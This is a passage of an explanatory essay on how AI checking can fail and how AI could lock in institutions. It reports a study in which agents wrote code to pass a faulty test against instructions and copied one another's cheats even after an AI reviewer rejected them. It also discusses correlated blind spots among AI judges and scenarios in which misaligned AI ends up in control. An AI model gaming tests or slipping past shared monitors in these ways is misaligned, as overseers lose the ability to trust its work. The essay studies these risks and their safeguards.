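independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges Kohli added, the total could never exceed about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view.

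Greater accuracy does not seem to stop models from sharing errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. On the same test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. Human errors also overlap, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

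A more capable judge can catch what a weaker model misses, but there is no stronger judge for the most capable model in the world. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), judges compared answers written with and without a user's feedback. When a small model wrote the answers, a much stronger judge preferred the version with feedback 81% of the time, and the small model itself preferred it 68% of the time. When the writer was nearly as capable as the judge, the judge preferred the version with feedback 55% of the time.

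Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a different danger, that AI agents might copy one another's cheating. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

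One of the experiments included an AI reviewer. Although it was the same model as the workers, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and the cheating still spread to 59 of the 172 workers who then saw it.

These results are good evidence that misconduct can spread among agents who share their work, at least on programming problems with a faulty test. They provide little evidence about shared blind spots, where neither the worker nor the reviewer recognises a fault, because the agents had rules specifying exactly what was forbidden. Vaid also did not test whether reviewers become more lenient after reading other reviewers' lenient verdicts. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments do not show how often one would appear in ordinary use.

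Developers could reduce shared errors by using more varied judges, but they may lose some accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel's votes became equivalent to those of 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just three leading models.

A better safeguard is to measure what the AI checkers miss. People could recheck a random sample of their verdicts, as engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, or plant faults and count how many the checkers find. People would know where the planted faults are, even if the model is too complex for anyone to check fully, but real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The measurements would also need repeating for each new model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that even if a judge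 stays the same, its error rate can change when the work it judges changes.

### Institutions that never die

The other three arguments suggest that AI could make correction fail. AI might also make some institutions almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It does not claim that anyone will build such an institution.

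First, the institution would need to preserve its goals. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its drafters would have thought of new problems, but an institution could store an entire AI mind that understood the goals and consult it about each new case. It could also keep many copies and follow the majority's answer. If each of five copies independently had a 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance of a corrupted majority would be about 1 in 100,000.

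The institution would then need staff who stayed loyal. AI systems could do every job, and the institution could test them thoroughly and regularly reset them to an earlier state before their goals had time to change. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from seeing it.

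Finally, it would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, perhaps because most major powers agreed to create it. It could then keep spare copies of everything it needed around the world and watch anyone who might build a rival. They are fairly confident about preserving goals and resisting enemies, but less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliable goals. They think that if nobody ever learns how, AI systems with the wrong goals are more likely to end up in control than people are to carry on as before.

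Past regimes ended partly because rulers died and because rulers needed other people's help. The deaths of the Tianqi emperor and Stalin gave critics in China and the Soviet Union an opening, and Korean officials and soldiers deposed King Yeonsangun. A government run by loyal AI systems would not age or depend on soldiers who might change sides. Its independence from human helpers may matter more than its not ageing, since Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if dictators did not age.

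Such an institution could preserve its founders' mistakes along with their goals. Keeping many copies protects against copying errors, but every copy would share any error in the original goal. Resetting the systems would also erase what they had learned. If they concluded from experience that the founders had been mistaken, the institution might treat that conclusion as a malfunction and remove it. The institution would also be especially exposed to drift as the world changed. Finnveden and colleagues note that it could avoid this by halting technological and social progress, but that would be a very large sacrifice for stability.

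The same methods could protect institutions for correction. Popes stopped calling regular councils because nobody could make them follow the timetable, but AI systems might be able to enforce such a timetable on any ruler. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could be good to have an institution that only certain approved processes could change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. People could then still correct the institution's goals, and a would-be tyrant could not abolish the vote. But someone would have to decide who may vote and what counts as a fair vote, and a mistake in those rules could be the hardest to correct.
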